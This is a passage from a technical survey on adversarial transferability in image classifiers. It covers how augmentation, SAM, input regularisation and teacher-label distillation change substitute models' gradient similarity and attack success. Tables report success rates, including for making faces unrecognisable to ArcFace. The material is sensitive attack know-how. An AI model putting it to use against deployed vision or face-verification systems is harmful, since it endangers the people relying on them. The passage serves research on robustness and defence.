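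The proof connects these two facts using the distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity $S$, which is $\sqrt{2-2S}$. An image that moves $c_F$ along the substitute's gradient therefore moves at least $c_F-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ along the victim's. The attack transfers when this lower bound exceeds $c_G$. The rest of the proof turns the comparison into a probability and subtracts the probability that either model was already wrong or the attack failed on the substitute. Zhang, Hu and colleagues corrected their version after a reader found an error.

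The substitute's smoothness enters the bound only through $c_F$, in the third term. A smoother substitute has a smaller $\bar\sigma_F$, hence a larger $c_F$ and a higher bound. Intuitively, the gradient at the original image remains useful farther from that image.

### What the bound says at measured similarities

Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured gradient similarity on CIFAR-10 between a ResNet-18 substitute and a VGG16 victim, two common convolutional networks. When neither model used any of the augmentations under study, the average cosine was 0.141, an angle of about 82 degrees. With a substitute trained with Mixup it was 0.035, or about 88 degrees. The square-root term is then

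$$\sqrt{2-2(0.141)}\approx1.31\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{2-2(0.035)}\approx1.39 .$$

These are averages, while the bound uses the worst image, so the true terms are at least this large.

To see what follows, take the case most favourable to the attacker, in which the attack always fools the substitute and neither model makes natural errors. The bound then simplifies to

$$\frac{c_F-c_G-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}}{\epsilon-c_G}.$$

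An image can move at most $\epsilon$ along any gradient, so $c_F$ is at most $\epsilon$. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that $c_G$ is small. If it is zero, the lower bound on the probability of transfer is at most $1-1.31=-0.31$ for the standard substitute and $-0.39$ for the one trained with Mixup. Since a probability is never negative, neither bound constrains how often the attack transfers. In practice, images crafted on the standard substitute fooled this victim 71% of the time at a budget of 8/255.

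A negative $c_G$ could make the bound positive, but this would assume the result, because it would mean that on every image the victim is more confident in some wrong class after the attack than it was in the correct class before. Without that assumption, the bound is above zero only if the worst-case cosine exceeds 0.5. The highest average cosine in these measurements was about 0.22.

The bound is therefore a qualitative guide to what should matter and in which direction, but it understates how much a change in similarity matters. The square-root term grew by only 6% when the cosine fell by three quarters. For a very small step, the attack's effect on the victim's loss is proportional to the cosine, so the Mixup substitute would have a quarter of the effect. A cosine of 0.141 is still well above the size of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space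 of CIFAR-10 images.

Experiments support the guide better than the formula. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared transfer success across substitutes trained in many different ways. For the VGG16 victim at a budget of 8/255, success correlated at 0.88 with gradient similarity and 0.70 with smoothness. Together, these two factors explained 90.6% of the variance, and adding the substitute's accuracy and fooling probability raised this only to 90.7%. But nearly all the substitutes were accurate and easy to fool, so those last two factors had little chance to explain differences in success. At larger budgets, smoothness mattered more and similarity less, which makes sense because the gradient can change direction more over a longer step.

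Smoothness doesn't always favour the attacker. Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \le\ \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on a clean image, $B$ is the largest gradient length and $\overline{S}$ is the highest gradient similarity. The bound applies only while the denominator is positive, which requires a small budget. A smaller $\beta$, meaning smoother models, lowers this upper bound and raises the lower bound. Whether two models share their errors therefore depends more on gradient similarity when the models are smooth.

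Yang and colleagues used this to defend an ensemble, a group of networks that classify images jointly. On MNIST, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had 0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale. When training also penalised large gradients near each image, to make the networks smoother, accuracy under the same attack was 93.0%. Smaller gradients can also protect a single network, so reduced transfer between the members may explain only part of the gain.

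### Why a shifted training distribution should lower similarity

The bound doesn't say how augmentation affects similarity. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose a hypothesis for that. Let $D$ be the distribution of natural images and labels, and $D'$ the distribution that an augmentation produces. If the victim learned from $D$ and the two distributions are far enough apart, then a substitute trained on $D'$ is likely to have a lower average gradient similarity to the victim than one trained on $D$:

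$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[S(F_{D'},G_D)\big]<\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[S(F_D,G_D)\big].$$

The intuition is that networks trained on the same examples rely on similar features, so the same small changes cause them to misclassify. The hypothesis isn't a theorem, and it doesn't specify how to measure the distance between distributions or how large that distance must be, which makes it hard to refute with a single counterexample.

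It was developed to explain why a little adversarial training improves a substitute and a lot makes it worse. Near a minimum of the loss, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can increase the loss by at most about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is again the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Adversarial training penalises this increase and so makes the network smoother. But adversarial images also tend to lie away from the natural ones, and farther away at larger budgets, which shifts the training distribution. In the measurements, smoothness improved quickly at small budgets and then levelled off, while similarity kept falling, so an intermediate budget gives the best substitute.

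Ordinary augmentation shifts the distribution too, but it need not bring the same gain in smoothness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured similarity under several augmentations and concluded that changing the labels may lower it more than changing the pixels does. The formula for cross-entropy suggests one way this could happen. If $z_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the resulting probability, the gradient is

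$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each term in the sum points towards one wrong class and away from the correct one, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. Suppose a network with standard training gives a picture of a cat 0.99 for cat, 0.008 for dog and 0.002 for the other eight classes combined. Dog then receives 80% of the total weight, so the gradient points mainly towards dog. Label smoothing with $p=0.1$ trains the network to give every wrong class about 0.011, so dog receives only 11% of the weight. The gradient then combines nine equally weighted terms and may point in quite a different direction. Mixup and CutMix choose the second image at random, so they too can lead the network to assign probability to classes that look nothing like a cat.

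Against the standard VGG16 victim, Cutout, which keeps the label, lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.141 to 0.103, while label smoothing, CutMix and Mixup all lowered it to below 0.05. This is not a controlled comparison of changing labels with changing pixels, because nobody knows which strength of Cutout corresponds to which strength of Mixup. If changing labels matters more, RandAugment should reduce a substitute's similarity to the victim less than Mixup does, because it keeps the labels. At a high magnitude, however, RandAugment could still change the pixels a lot.

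An attacker rarely knows the victim's training distribution, so a more general version of the hypothesis is that a substitute trained on natural data is, on average over many possible victims, more similar to the victim than one trained on augmented data. There can be exceptions, such as when the substitute and the victim both use Mixup.

Exchanging $F$ and $G$ also leaves the cosine similarity of their gradients unchanged, so augmenting only the victim should reduce transfer from a standard substitute as well. With a Mixup-trained victim, the average cosine similarity was 0.038. Such a victim could resist transferred images simply because its gradients are unusual, even if a white-box attack would fool it as easily as one trained without Mixup.

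### Mixup and the victim's own robustness

Other theoretical work examines whether augmentation makes the victim itself harder to fool. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) rewrites Mixup as a perturbation of single images. A blended image is one training image moved part of the way towards another. Each pair of images can occur in either order, and the loss is linear in the label, so one can rearrange the total loss so that each blended image carries only one of the two original labels. This changes the distribution of the mixing weight $\lambda$. In the common setting where all mixing weights are equally likely to begin with, the average distance moved, $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$, becomes one third of the way to the other image.

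Expanding the loss around the original image then gives

$$L^{\text{mix}}\approx L^{\text{std}}+R_1+R_2+R_3,$$

where the three extra terms involve the first and second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the image.

For a linear classifier with two classes and the logistic loss, Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that this approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the adversarial loss,

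$$\tilde L^{\text{mix}}\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(\epsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt d;\,x_i,y_i\big),\qquad \epsilon_{\text{mix}}=R\,c_x\,\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda].$$

The right-hand side is the average loss under the worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This radius also covers any attack that changes each value by at most $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}$. $R$ is the smallest absolute cosine between the classifier's weights and any training image, and every image has length at least $c_x\sqrt d$. If training makes the Mixup loss small, the adversarial loss within this radius must also be small. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation, so it would also apply to transferred images.

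The radius can be tiny. If $c_x=0.5$ on a 0–1 scale, which is plausible for images of medium brightness, and $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]=1/3$, then $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}=R/6$. With $R=0.02$, the radius is about 0.0033, less than one of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Protection against a budget of 8/255 would require an $R$ of about 0.19, which means every training image would need a value at least that high. One image close to the decision boundary can bring $R$ almost to zero. However, the theorem also has a version with a separate radius for each image, and $R$ tended to increase during training in numerical tests.

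The theorem also assumes that the classifier gets every training image right, which large networks often do, and that a quadratic approximation of both losses is accurate enough. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the approximation for Mixup with logistic regression and a two-layer network on a simple two-dimensional dataset. They extended the result to networks with ReLU activations and max-pooling, two standard components of image classifiers. They concluded only that Mixup by itself can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step attacks such as FGSM, and left protection against PGD and other multi-step attacks as an open question.

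### Flat minima and images close to the original

RandAugment, AugMix and other label-preserving augmentations need a different explanation. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) gives one based on flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely raise the training loss. Smoothness, in contrast, concerns changes to the image.

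Their argument has one main condition. For some radius $\gamma_A>0$, the augmentation must be able to produce every image within that distance of the original:

$$P_A(x+\delta\mid x)>0\quad\text{for all }\|\delta\|\le\gamma_A .$$

A network that fits all the augmented images has a low loss everywhere near each original. Yoo and Yoon show that a small change to the image has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights, so a low loss around the images implies a low loss around the weights. The minimum is then at least as flat as without augmentation. They then use an existing result that links flatness to a tighter limit on the error when test data differ from training data.

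The condition is very demanding if taken literally. RandAugment with two operations can rotate a photograph and change its contrast, but it can't produce every small pattern of pixel changes in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yoo and Yoon tested a weaker version by measuring the share of augmented images that fall within a given Euclidean distance of the original, in any direction. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results for five augmentations. PixMix blends other pictures into the image, while DeepAugment and StyleAug restyle it with neural networks. Sharpness is one of three flatness measures in the study, and lower values mean a flatter minimum. The last two columns give error rates under PGD.

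| Training | Within 0.05 (%) | Within 0.5 (%) | Sharpness | Error, $L_2$ attack (%) | Error, $L_\infty$ attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 8.98 | 98.72 | 99.94 |
| AugMix | 1.07 | 9.93 | 8.35 | 92.78 | 99.67 |
| RandAugment | 0.60 | 3.78 | 7.95 | 95.92 | 99.93 |
| PixMix | 0.11 | 0.12 | 8.00 | 90.11 | 99.60 |
| DeepAugment | 0.00 | 0.01 | 13.49 | 98.37 | 99.99 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.82 | 99.67 | 99.98 |

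The three augmentations that sometimes stay close to the original produced flatter minima, but the table doesn't support Yoo and Yoon's further conclusion that denser coverage brings larger gains in robustness. PixMix had about an eightieth of AugMix's coverage within a distance of 0.5 and still had the lowest error under both attacks. RandAugment's share was already 0.60% within a distance of 0.01 and barely higher within 0.1. This suggests that most of these images were exact copies, probably from drawing the identity operation every time, and exact copies don't cover a neighbourhood.

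More importantly for security, every network failed almost completely under the $L_\infty$ attack. The theory's error bound gives a reason to expect little help from augmentation here. It includes a term for how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, and adversarial images can differ so systematically that this term alone makes the bound useless. The theory fits noise, blur and other common corruptions better, and AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix all substantially reduced errors on these corruptions on CIFAR-100. The theory doesn't cover Mixup or other augmentations that change labels.

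### Why crafting-time transformations can still help

If training on transformed images tends to make a substitute worse, it may seem odd that transforming the image during the attack makes it better. The two procedures average over the same transformations $T$ but adjust different things:

$$\text{training:}\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[L(\theta,T(x),y)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{crafting:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[L(\theta,T(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

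Averaging over transformed images during training changes the weights $\theta$, so the network has different features and gradients even on untransformed images, and these may resemble the victim's less. Averaging while crafting the attack leaves the weights fixed and combines the network's gradients over several versions of the image, so a direction that works only at one exact position or scale tends to cancel out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the result as imitating a flatter loss surface. The attack gains some of the benefit of a smoother substitute without training the substitute on a shifted distribution.

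A toy calculation shows how much averaging could help. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that other networks share and a perpendicular part of length 3 that is specific to this network and this version of the image. The cosine between the gradient and the shared direction is $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$. If the specific parts of nine versions are independent, their average has length $3/\sqrt9=1$, and the cosine rises to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Real gains are smaller because all nine gradients come from the same network, and many of its peculiarities appear in all of them. Strong distortions can also destroy the shared part, as happened when the Ultimate Combo study chained its augmentations.

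Both effects can occur in the same attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a vision transformer trained with Mixup and RandAugment as an ImageNet substitute. Vision transformers are image networks that usually need heavy augmentation. Images crafted on the substitute with plain PGD fooled a DenseNet-121 victim 37.6% of the time. An attack with momentum and randomly transformed inputs raised this to 75.3% without changing the substitute's weights.

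## Controlled experiments on how the substitute is trained

A fair test of augmentation in the substitute compares substitutes that differ only in augmentation, using the same attack algorithm and the same victims. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran such an experiment on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 substitutes from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 substitutes, already trained on ImageNet, for 50 epochs. They tested Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing at five strengths each, with three random seeds per setting. Each dataset had four victims whose architectures differed from the substitute's, and in the main experiment all victims were trained without these four augmentations.

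For Mixup and CutMix, the strength is the probability of mixing a training image, from 0.1 to 0.9. For Cutout, it is the maximum side length of the blank region, and for label smoothing, it is the probability taken from the correct class, from 0.1 to 0.5. The paper describes its baseline as training without augmentation, but the baseline's 94.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that it used the usual flips and crops, because a ResNet-18 trained without them normally scores several points lower.

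### Four augmentations against victims without them

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for untargeted PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 victim, with a budget of 8/255. The accuracies are for the substitutes on clean test images.

| Substitute's training | Success, weakest setting (%) | Success, strongest setting (%) | Accuracy, weakest (%) | Accuracy, strongest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | – | 94.4 | – |
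| Mixup | 57.1 | 31.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| CutMix | 46.4 | 19.5 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Cutout | 78.7 | 63.9 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Label smoothing | 47.5 | 50.7 | 94.8 | 94.4 |

Mixing one training image in ten lowered the attack's success rate by 23 points with Mixup and 34 with CutMix. The strongest CutMix setting reduced the success rate to less than a quarter of its original value. Strong Cutout lowered it by 16 points, but weak Cutout made no clear difference, given error bars of two to three points on either side. Label smoothing lowered it by about 30 points at both its weakest and strongest settings. Results were similar for the other three victim models. Across all four, the success rate was between 71% and 93% with standard substitutes and between 16% and 23% with substitutes trained using the strongest CutMix setting.

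The success rate of targeted attacks fell even more in relative terms. Attacks made with the standard substitute caused the same ResNet-50 victim to predict the intended wrong class 39.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the substitute trained with the strongest Mixup and 2.8% for the one trained with the strongest CutMix.

These differences could partly reflect how well PGD suits each substitute, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack. Attacks from the standard substitute then succeeded 62.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the strongest Mixup and 21.9% for the strongest CutMix. The rates for label smoothing were much closer to the baseline, at 51% to 55%, with error bars of 8 to 14 points. Mixup and CutMix therefore lower the success rate with either attack, but it is less certain that label smoothing does so on CIFAR-10.

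On ImageNette, label smoothing clearly reduced transfer under both attacks. With PGD at 8/255, images crafted on the standard substitute fooled a DenseNet-121 victim 42.7% of the time. Label smoothing reduced this to 14.7% at its weakest setting and 10.2% at its strongest. The corresponding rates were 22.7% and 12.0% for Mixup, 18.1% and 9.3% for CutMix, and 40.5% and 34.5% for Cutout, which again had little effect. All these substitutes started from the same kind of ImageNet weights as the baseline, so an attacker who downloads a good substitute can still make it less effective by fine-tuning it with the wrong augmentation.

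The table also shows that clean accuracy is a poor guide for an attacker choosing a substitute. The most accurate CIFAR-10 substitute, trained with strong Mixup, was one of the worst for transfer. An attacker who chose it would have gained 1.7 points of test accuracy and lost 49 points of transfer success. Automated policies such as AutoAugment and RandAugment are also chosen by clean accuracy.

### Smoothness, similarity and success

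Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured the two properties of the substitute that the transferability bound suggests should matter, smoothness and gradient similarity. Label smoothing made the substitutes smoother on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and more so at higher strengths. Mixup, CutMix and Cutout mostly made them less smooth on CIFAR-10, though the effect did not grow steadily with strength. On ImageNette these three had no consistent effect on smoothness, and the measurements varied widely between seeds. Label smoothing is the most informative case because it improved smoothness but reduced gradient similarity, and transfer got worse. On CIFAR-10, Mixup and CutMix usually made both properties worse for the attacker.

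Cutout reduced similarity slightly on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNette. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest this is because removing part of an image doesn't erase what a pretrained network has already learned about the whole.

Similarity and smoothness also correlated with transfer success for victims other than the VGG16 model discussed earlier. On ImageNette, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for similarity and from 0.41 to 0.63 for smoothness. Across both datasets, similarity had the higher correlation in 22 of the 24 combinations of victim and budget, and both exceptions were at the largest budget, 16/255.

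An attacker can measure smoothness on the substitute alone, but measuring its similarity to the victim requires the victim's gradients, which are unavailable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead compared substitutes with each other. If a training method produces gradients that agree with those from many other methods, it is a reasonable choice against an unknown victim. Sharpness-aware minimisation did best on this test among the methods that didn't directly control the gradients with respect to the image.

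### Training changes that strengthen a substitute

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that networks given mild adversarial training make better substitutes than standard ones, but that transfer gets worse again once robustness passes an optimum. They speculated that highly robust networks discard small features that ordinary victims still rely on. This is compatible with the later explanation that transfer gets worse because gradient similarity falls, since a substitute that ignores some of the victim's features should also have gradients less similar to the victim's.

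The useful training budgets are small. For ImageNet, the recommended budget is a Euclidean length of 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, whereas an attack that alters each value by up to 8/255 can change a 224-by-224 colour image by about 12. Even with a small budget, adversarial training with ten attack steps per batch takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that keep the training loss low even after a small change to the weights. At each step it

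1. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$,
2. moves a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, and
3. computes the gradient again there and uses it to update the original weights.

The gradient for the update is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}\right).$$

Input regularisation acts on the image side instead. One version adds the length of the loss gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ to the training loss, so the network learns to react less to small changes in the pixels. Jacobian regularisation does the same for the raw class scores $f(x)$:

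$$L_{\text{JR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_F\Big].$$

The last term is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. SAM and input regularisation leave the training images and labels unchanged, so unlike augmentation, they don't shift the training distribution.

The next table compares these methods at a budget of 8/255. The cosine in the last column is the average gradient similarity to a standard VGG16 victim on CIFAR-10.

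| Substitute's training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 victim (%) | ImageNette, DenseNet-121 victim (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 42.7 | 0.141 |
| Mild adversarial training | 87.8 | 68.7 | 0.139 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 96.0 | 85.6 | 0.139 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 94.1 | 87.0 | 0.185 |
| SAM | 97.5 | 72.8 | 0.196 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 98.6 | 93.6 | 0.219 |

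Input gradient regularisation raised success by 16 points on CIFAR-10 while leaving the cosine similarity almost unchanged, which suggests that smoothness helps even without greater similarity. SAM improved smoothness less but similarity more. It was usually the better method on CIFAR-10 and usually the worse one on ImageNette, so neither property is always more important. Combining SAM with Jacobian regularisation gave the highest similarity and the best results in both columns. Many of the CIFAR-10 success rates are close to 100%, so the differences between methods are clearer at a smaller perturbation budget. At 4/255, the combination fooled the ResNet-50 victim 83.1% of the time, compared with 76.1% for SAM and 54.3% for the standard substitute.

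Mild adversarial training helped on average but not in every case. Against a DenseNet-121 victim on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it lowered the success rate from 70.7% to 65.3%.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, reached a similar conclusion about SAM while studying early stopping. Earlier work had found that stopping a substitute's training early makes it transfer better, and had attributed this to networks learning general, robust features before brittle ones. Gubri and colleagues found evidence against that explanation and linked the effect to the sharpness of the loss around the weights. They compared seven training methods that reduce sharpness, and SAM consistently beat early stopping, by up to 28.8 percentage points.

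It is still unclear why flat weights should make a network's gradients more typical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conjecture that a SAM solution behaves like an average over many networks, so attacking it resembles attacking an ensemble. Further training can reduce the advantage. When they fine-tuned a SAM substitute with ordinary gradient descent at a high learning rate and attacked a collection of the resulting networks, success against the ResNet-50 victim at 8/255 fell from 97.5% to 93.1%. Fine-tuning with SAM instead raised it to 98.9%.

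### Training methods compared across many victims

An improvement measured with plain PGD may shrink when the attacker also uses a better crafting algorithm. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with TA-Bench, a benchmark that covers more than 30 attack methods and 25 ImageNet models. The attacks used 5,000 images that all the victims classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255, and each victim kept its normal resizing and cropping.

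The simple attack was an iterated version of FGSM. The strong attack added momentum, random noise, shifts and resizing, and it also dropped random patches of the perturbation. TA-Bench reports the victims' accuracy on the adversarial images. The victims classified every clean image correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus that accuracy. The rates given here are averages over nine victims, with ResNet-50 as the substitute.

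| Substitute training method | Simple attack (%) | Strong attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pretrained network | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| RFA (adversarial training) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| DRA | 51.5 | 48.9 |
| LGV | 25.2 | 68.2 |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6 | 72.9 |

DRA fine-tunes the substitute so that its gradients push images away from the natural distribution. LGV fine-tunes the substitute at a high learning rate and collects many versions of the network during training. MoreBayesian trains the substitute to represent a distribution of networks instead of a single one.

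The ranking differs greatly between the columns. Adversarial training was the best method with the simple attack, raising success by 40 points, but with the strong attack it was 7 points worse than the unmodified network. Random transformations during crafting probably supply much of the benefit of a smoother substitute, while the loss of similarity to the victims remains. LGV and MoreBayesian kept an advantage under both attacks. The methods' settings were tuned against the same nine victims, but on separate images. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusions with 15 further victims.

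TA-Bench includes neither SAM nor a comparison of augmentations, so it can't directly confirm the results of Zhang, Hu and colleagues. Their own tests with stronger crafting algorithms are encouraging for SAM. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD on a substitute trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation beat attacks that used momentum and random resizing on a standard substitute. Adding momentum and random resizing to the attack on a SAM substitute, also on CIFAR-10, improved the attack further.

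An attacker can also combine differently trained networks instead of looking for the best one. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) build their set of substitutes from convolutional and transformer-like networks, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They argue that a mixed set is more likely to include the weaknesses of an unknown victim. They don't vary the augmentation, but by the same logic a network trained with Mixup could be a poor substitute alone and still be useful in a group.

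### Mixed images with a teacher's labels

One result seems to contradict the experiment on Mixup and CutMix. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, used these very augmentations to make substitutes better. Their "dark surrogate model" learns from a teacher, an ordinary network already trained on the same task. For each training image $x$, the method

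1. creates an augmented image $x^{\text{mix}}$ with CutMix, Mixup or Cutout,
2. runs the teacher on $x^{\text{mix}}$ and records its probabilities for all classes, and
3. trains the substitute to reproduce those probabilities.

The teacher's probabilities replace the usual label entirely. If CutMix pastes a square from a truck photograph over a quarter of a cat photograph, the usual label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 truck, even if the square contains only road. Given the combined image, a teacher might output 0.92 cat, 0.05 dog and 0.03 truck. This information about which classes an image resembles is known as "dark knowledge".

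On CIFAR-10, images crafted with FGSM on a standard ResNet-18 substitute fooled a DenseNet-121 victim 73.0% of the time. Training the substitute on teacher labels raised this to 74.1%, and adding CutMix raised it to 90.7%. The largest gain was 27 points, for a DenseNet-121 substitute and a ResNet-18 victim. Teacher labels alone made little difference because the teacher's confidence was almost 100% on nearly every ordinary training image, so its predictions hardly differed from the original labels. Its confidence was clearly lower on about 40% of the images mixed with CutMix.

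The decisive comparison used ImageNet. Yang, Xiao and Yu trained ResNet-18 substitutes with PyTorch's example recipe, which already includes random crops and flips, and attacked nine victims, six of which had some defence. The attack combined momentum with random transformations and had a budget of 16/255. Averaging their results over the nine victims gives:

| ResNet-18 substitute | Labels | Average success (%) |
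|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | 60.4 |
| Cutout | original | 58.4 |
| Mixup | usual mixed | 53.5 |
| CutMix | usual mixed | 52.0 |
| CutMix | teacher's | 78.3 |

With the usual labels, all three augmentations reduced transfer. Cutout did the least harm and CutMix the most, as in the main CIFAR-10 results of Zhang, Hu and colleagues. This attack was much stronger than plain PGD, so a better crafting method is unlikely to remove the harm. Transfer fell less than on CIFAR-10, but the dataset, attack and budget all differed.

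The last two rows differ only in their labels, and the gap is 26 points. Since the images in both rows are equally unnatural, this weakens the explanation that mixed images harm a substitute by shifting the training distribution. It also refines the finding that changing labels does more damage than changing pixels, because the teacher changes the labels too. Label smoothing and the usual CutMix labels assign probabilities by a fixed formula, whereas the teacher's depend on what is in the image.

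A plausible explanation is that the substitute learns how an ordinary network responds to a much wider range of images, including those between two classes, so its gradients resemble those of other ordinary networks. Imitation can't fully explain the result, though, because the dark model transferred much better than the teacher it imitated. The dark model may also be smoother. Yang, Xiao and Yu measured neither gradient similarity nor smoothness, so their experiment can't separate these effects.

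In an older method that blends the teacher's probabilities with the original label, transfer improved as the teacher's share increased and was best when the original label wasn't used at all. The choice of teacher also matters. A DenseNet-121 substitute averaged 60.0% with standard training, 79.6% with a DenseNet-121 teacher and 90.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher. But a ResNet-18 substitute did worse with a DenseNet-121 teacher than with a ResNet-18 teacher, so a different architecture isn't always better.

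The method can be combined with mild adversarial training. With a slightly robust ResNet-18 as the teacher, targeted success rates were 7 to 18 points higher than when the attack used that robust network directly. The method also works against face verification systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. When Yang, Xiao and Yu attacked one called ArcFace, attempts to make a person unrecognisable succeeded 77.4% of the time with a standard substitute, 84.2% with teacher labels and 90.3% with both teacher labels and CutMix.

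Gains of this size may not require retraining. *RaPA* (2025) reports comparable or better transfer from randomly pruning a substitute's parameters, with no further training.

### What is known about RandAugment

The closest evidence on RandAugment comes from vision transformers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared two publicly available versions of ViT-B/16 as ImageNet substitutes. One was pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with Mixup and RandAugment, while the other was trained from scratch on ImageNet with SAM. They made the same comparison for ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches. The table gives the success rates for plain PGD with a budget of 16/255. The average covers six convolutional victims, some of them adversarially trained.

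| Substitute | Clean accuracy (%) | DenseNet-121 victim (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Mixup and RandAugment | 84.5 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 80.2 | 69.9 | 60.6 |
| ViT-B/32, Mixup and RandAugment | 80.7 | 35.7 | 39.3 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 73.7 | 55.8 | 55.0 |

The SAM versions were less accurate, but adversarial examples crafted on them transferred much better. A stronger attack narrowed the gap without closing it, raising the success rate against DenseNet-121 to 75.3% for the augmented ViT-B/16 and 95.6% for the SAM version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that heavy augmentation is one reason vision transformers had a reputation as poor substitutes.

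The comparison can't show what RandAugment contributed. The two versions differ in pretraining, augmentation and use of SAM, and SAM alone brought large gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Even if augmentation explains part of the gap, that part may be due entirely to Mixup, given how much damage Mixup did when tested alone.

In Li and colleagues' TA-Bench, an unmodified ViT-B was a slightly worse substitute than ResNet-50 under the simple attack (average success rates of 9.7% and 12.2%) but slightly better under the strong attack (67.3% and 64.3%). The supposed weakness of transformers as substitutes therefore depends partly on the crafting algorithm. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B also performed quite differently as substitutes, although they share an architecture. With one attack designed for transformers, their average success rates were 64.1%, 81.4% and 75.3%. The training procedure clearly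 matters, but these three networks differ in much more than their augmentation.

A literature search found no experiment in which RandAugment is the only difference between two substitutes, although one may exist. Cutout is the most similar augmentation tested, because it also keeps the label. If RandAugment behaves similarly, it would weaken the attack slightly at low magnitude and noticeably more at high magnitude. However, RandAugment applies rotations and colour changes to almost every image, and these could easily affect gradients differently from Cutout's blank square.

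## Experiments with substitutes trained on the victim's answers

The substitutes described so far learned from thousands of correctly labeled images. An attacker who has only a hundred images but can query the victim needs augmentation to create more images to send, and uses the victim's answers as their labels. The substitute now has to copy the victim, including its errors.

Let $O(x)$ be the victim's answer to an image $x$, and let $T$ be an augmentation such as a rotation. The attacker can add either of two training examples:

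$$\big(T(x),\,O(T(x))\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\big(T(x),\,O(x)\big).$$

The left-hand example requires one more query and records the victim's label for the rotated image. The right-hand example requires no extra query because it reuses the original image's label, but that label is correct only if the victim would classify both images the same way. If the victim classifies a rotated 6 as a 9, the substitute can learn this change from the queried label, but the reused label would train it to predict 6, which doesn't match the victim.

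### Jacobian-based dataset augmentation

Papernot and colleagues first tried random noise as queries, but their substitutes failed to learn from the answers. They then used the substitute itself to choose the images. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ contains the derivatives of the substitute's class probabilities with respect to the pixel values. The row for the class that the victim assigned, $J_F(x)[O(x)]$, gives the direction in which each pixel changes that probability. If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds of augmentation, the next set is

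$$S_{\rho+1}=S_\rho\cup\big\{x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big):x\in S_\rho\big\}.$$

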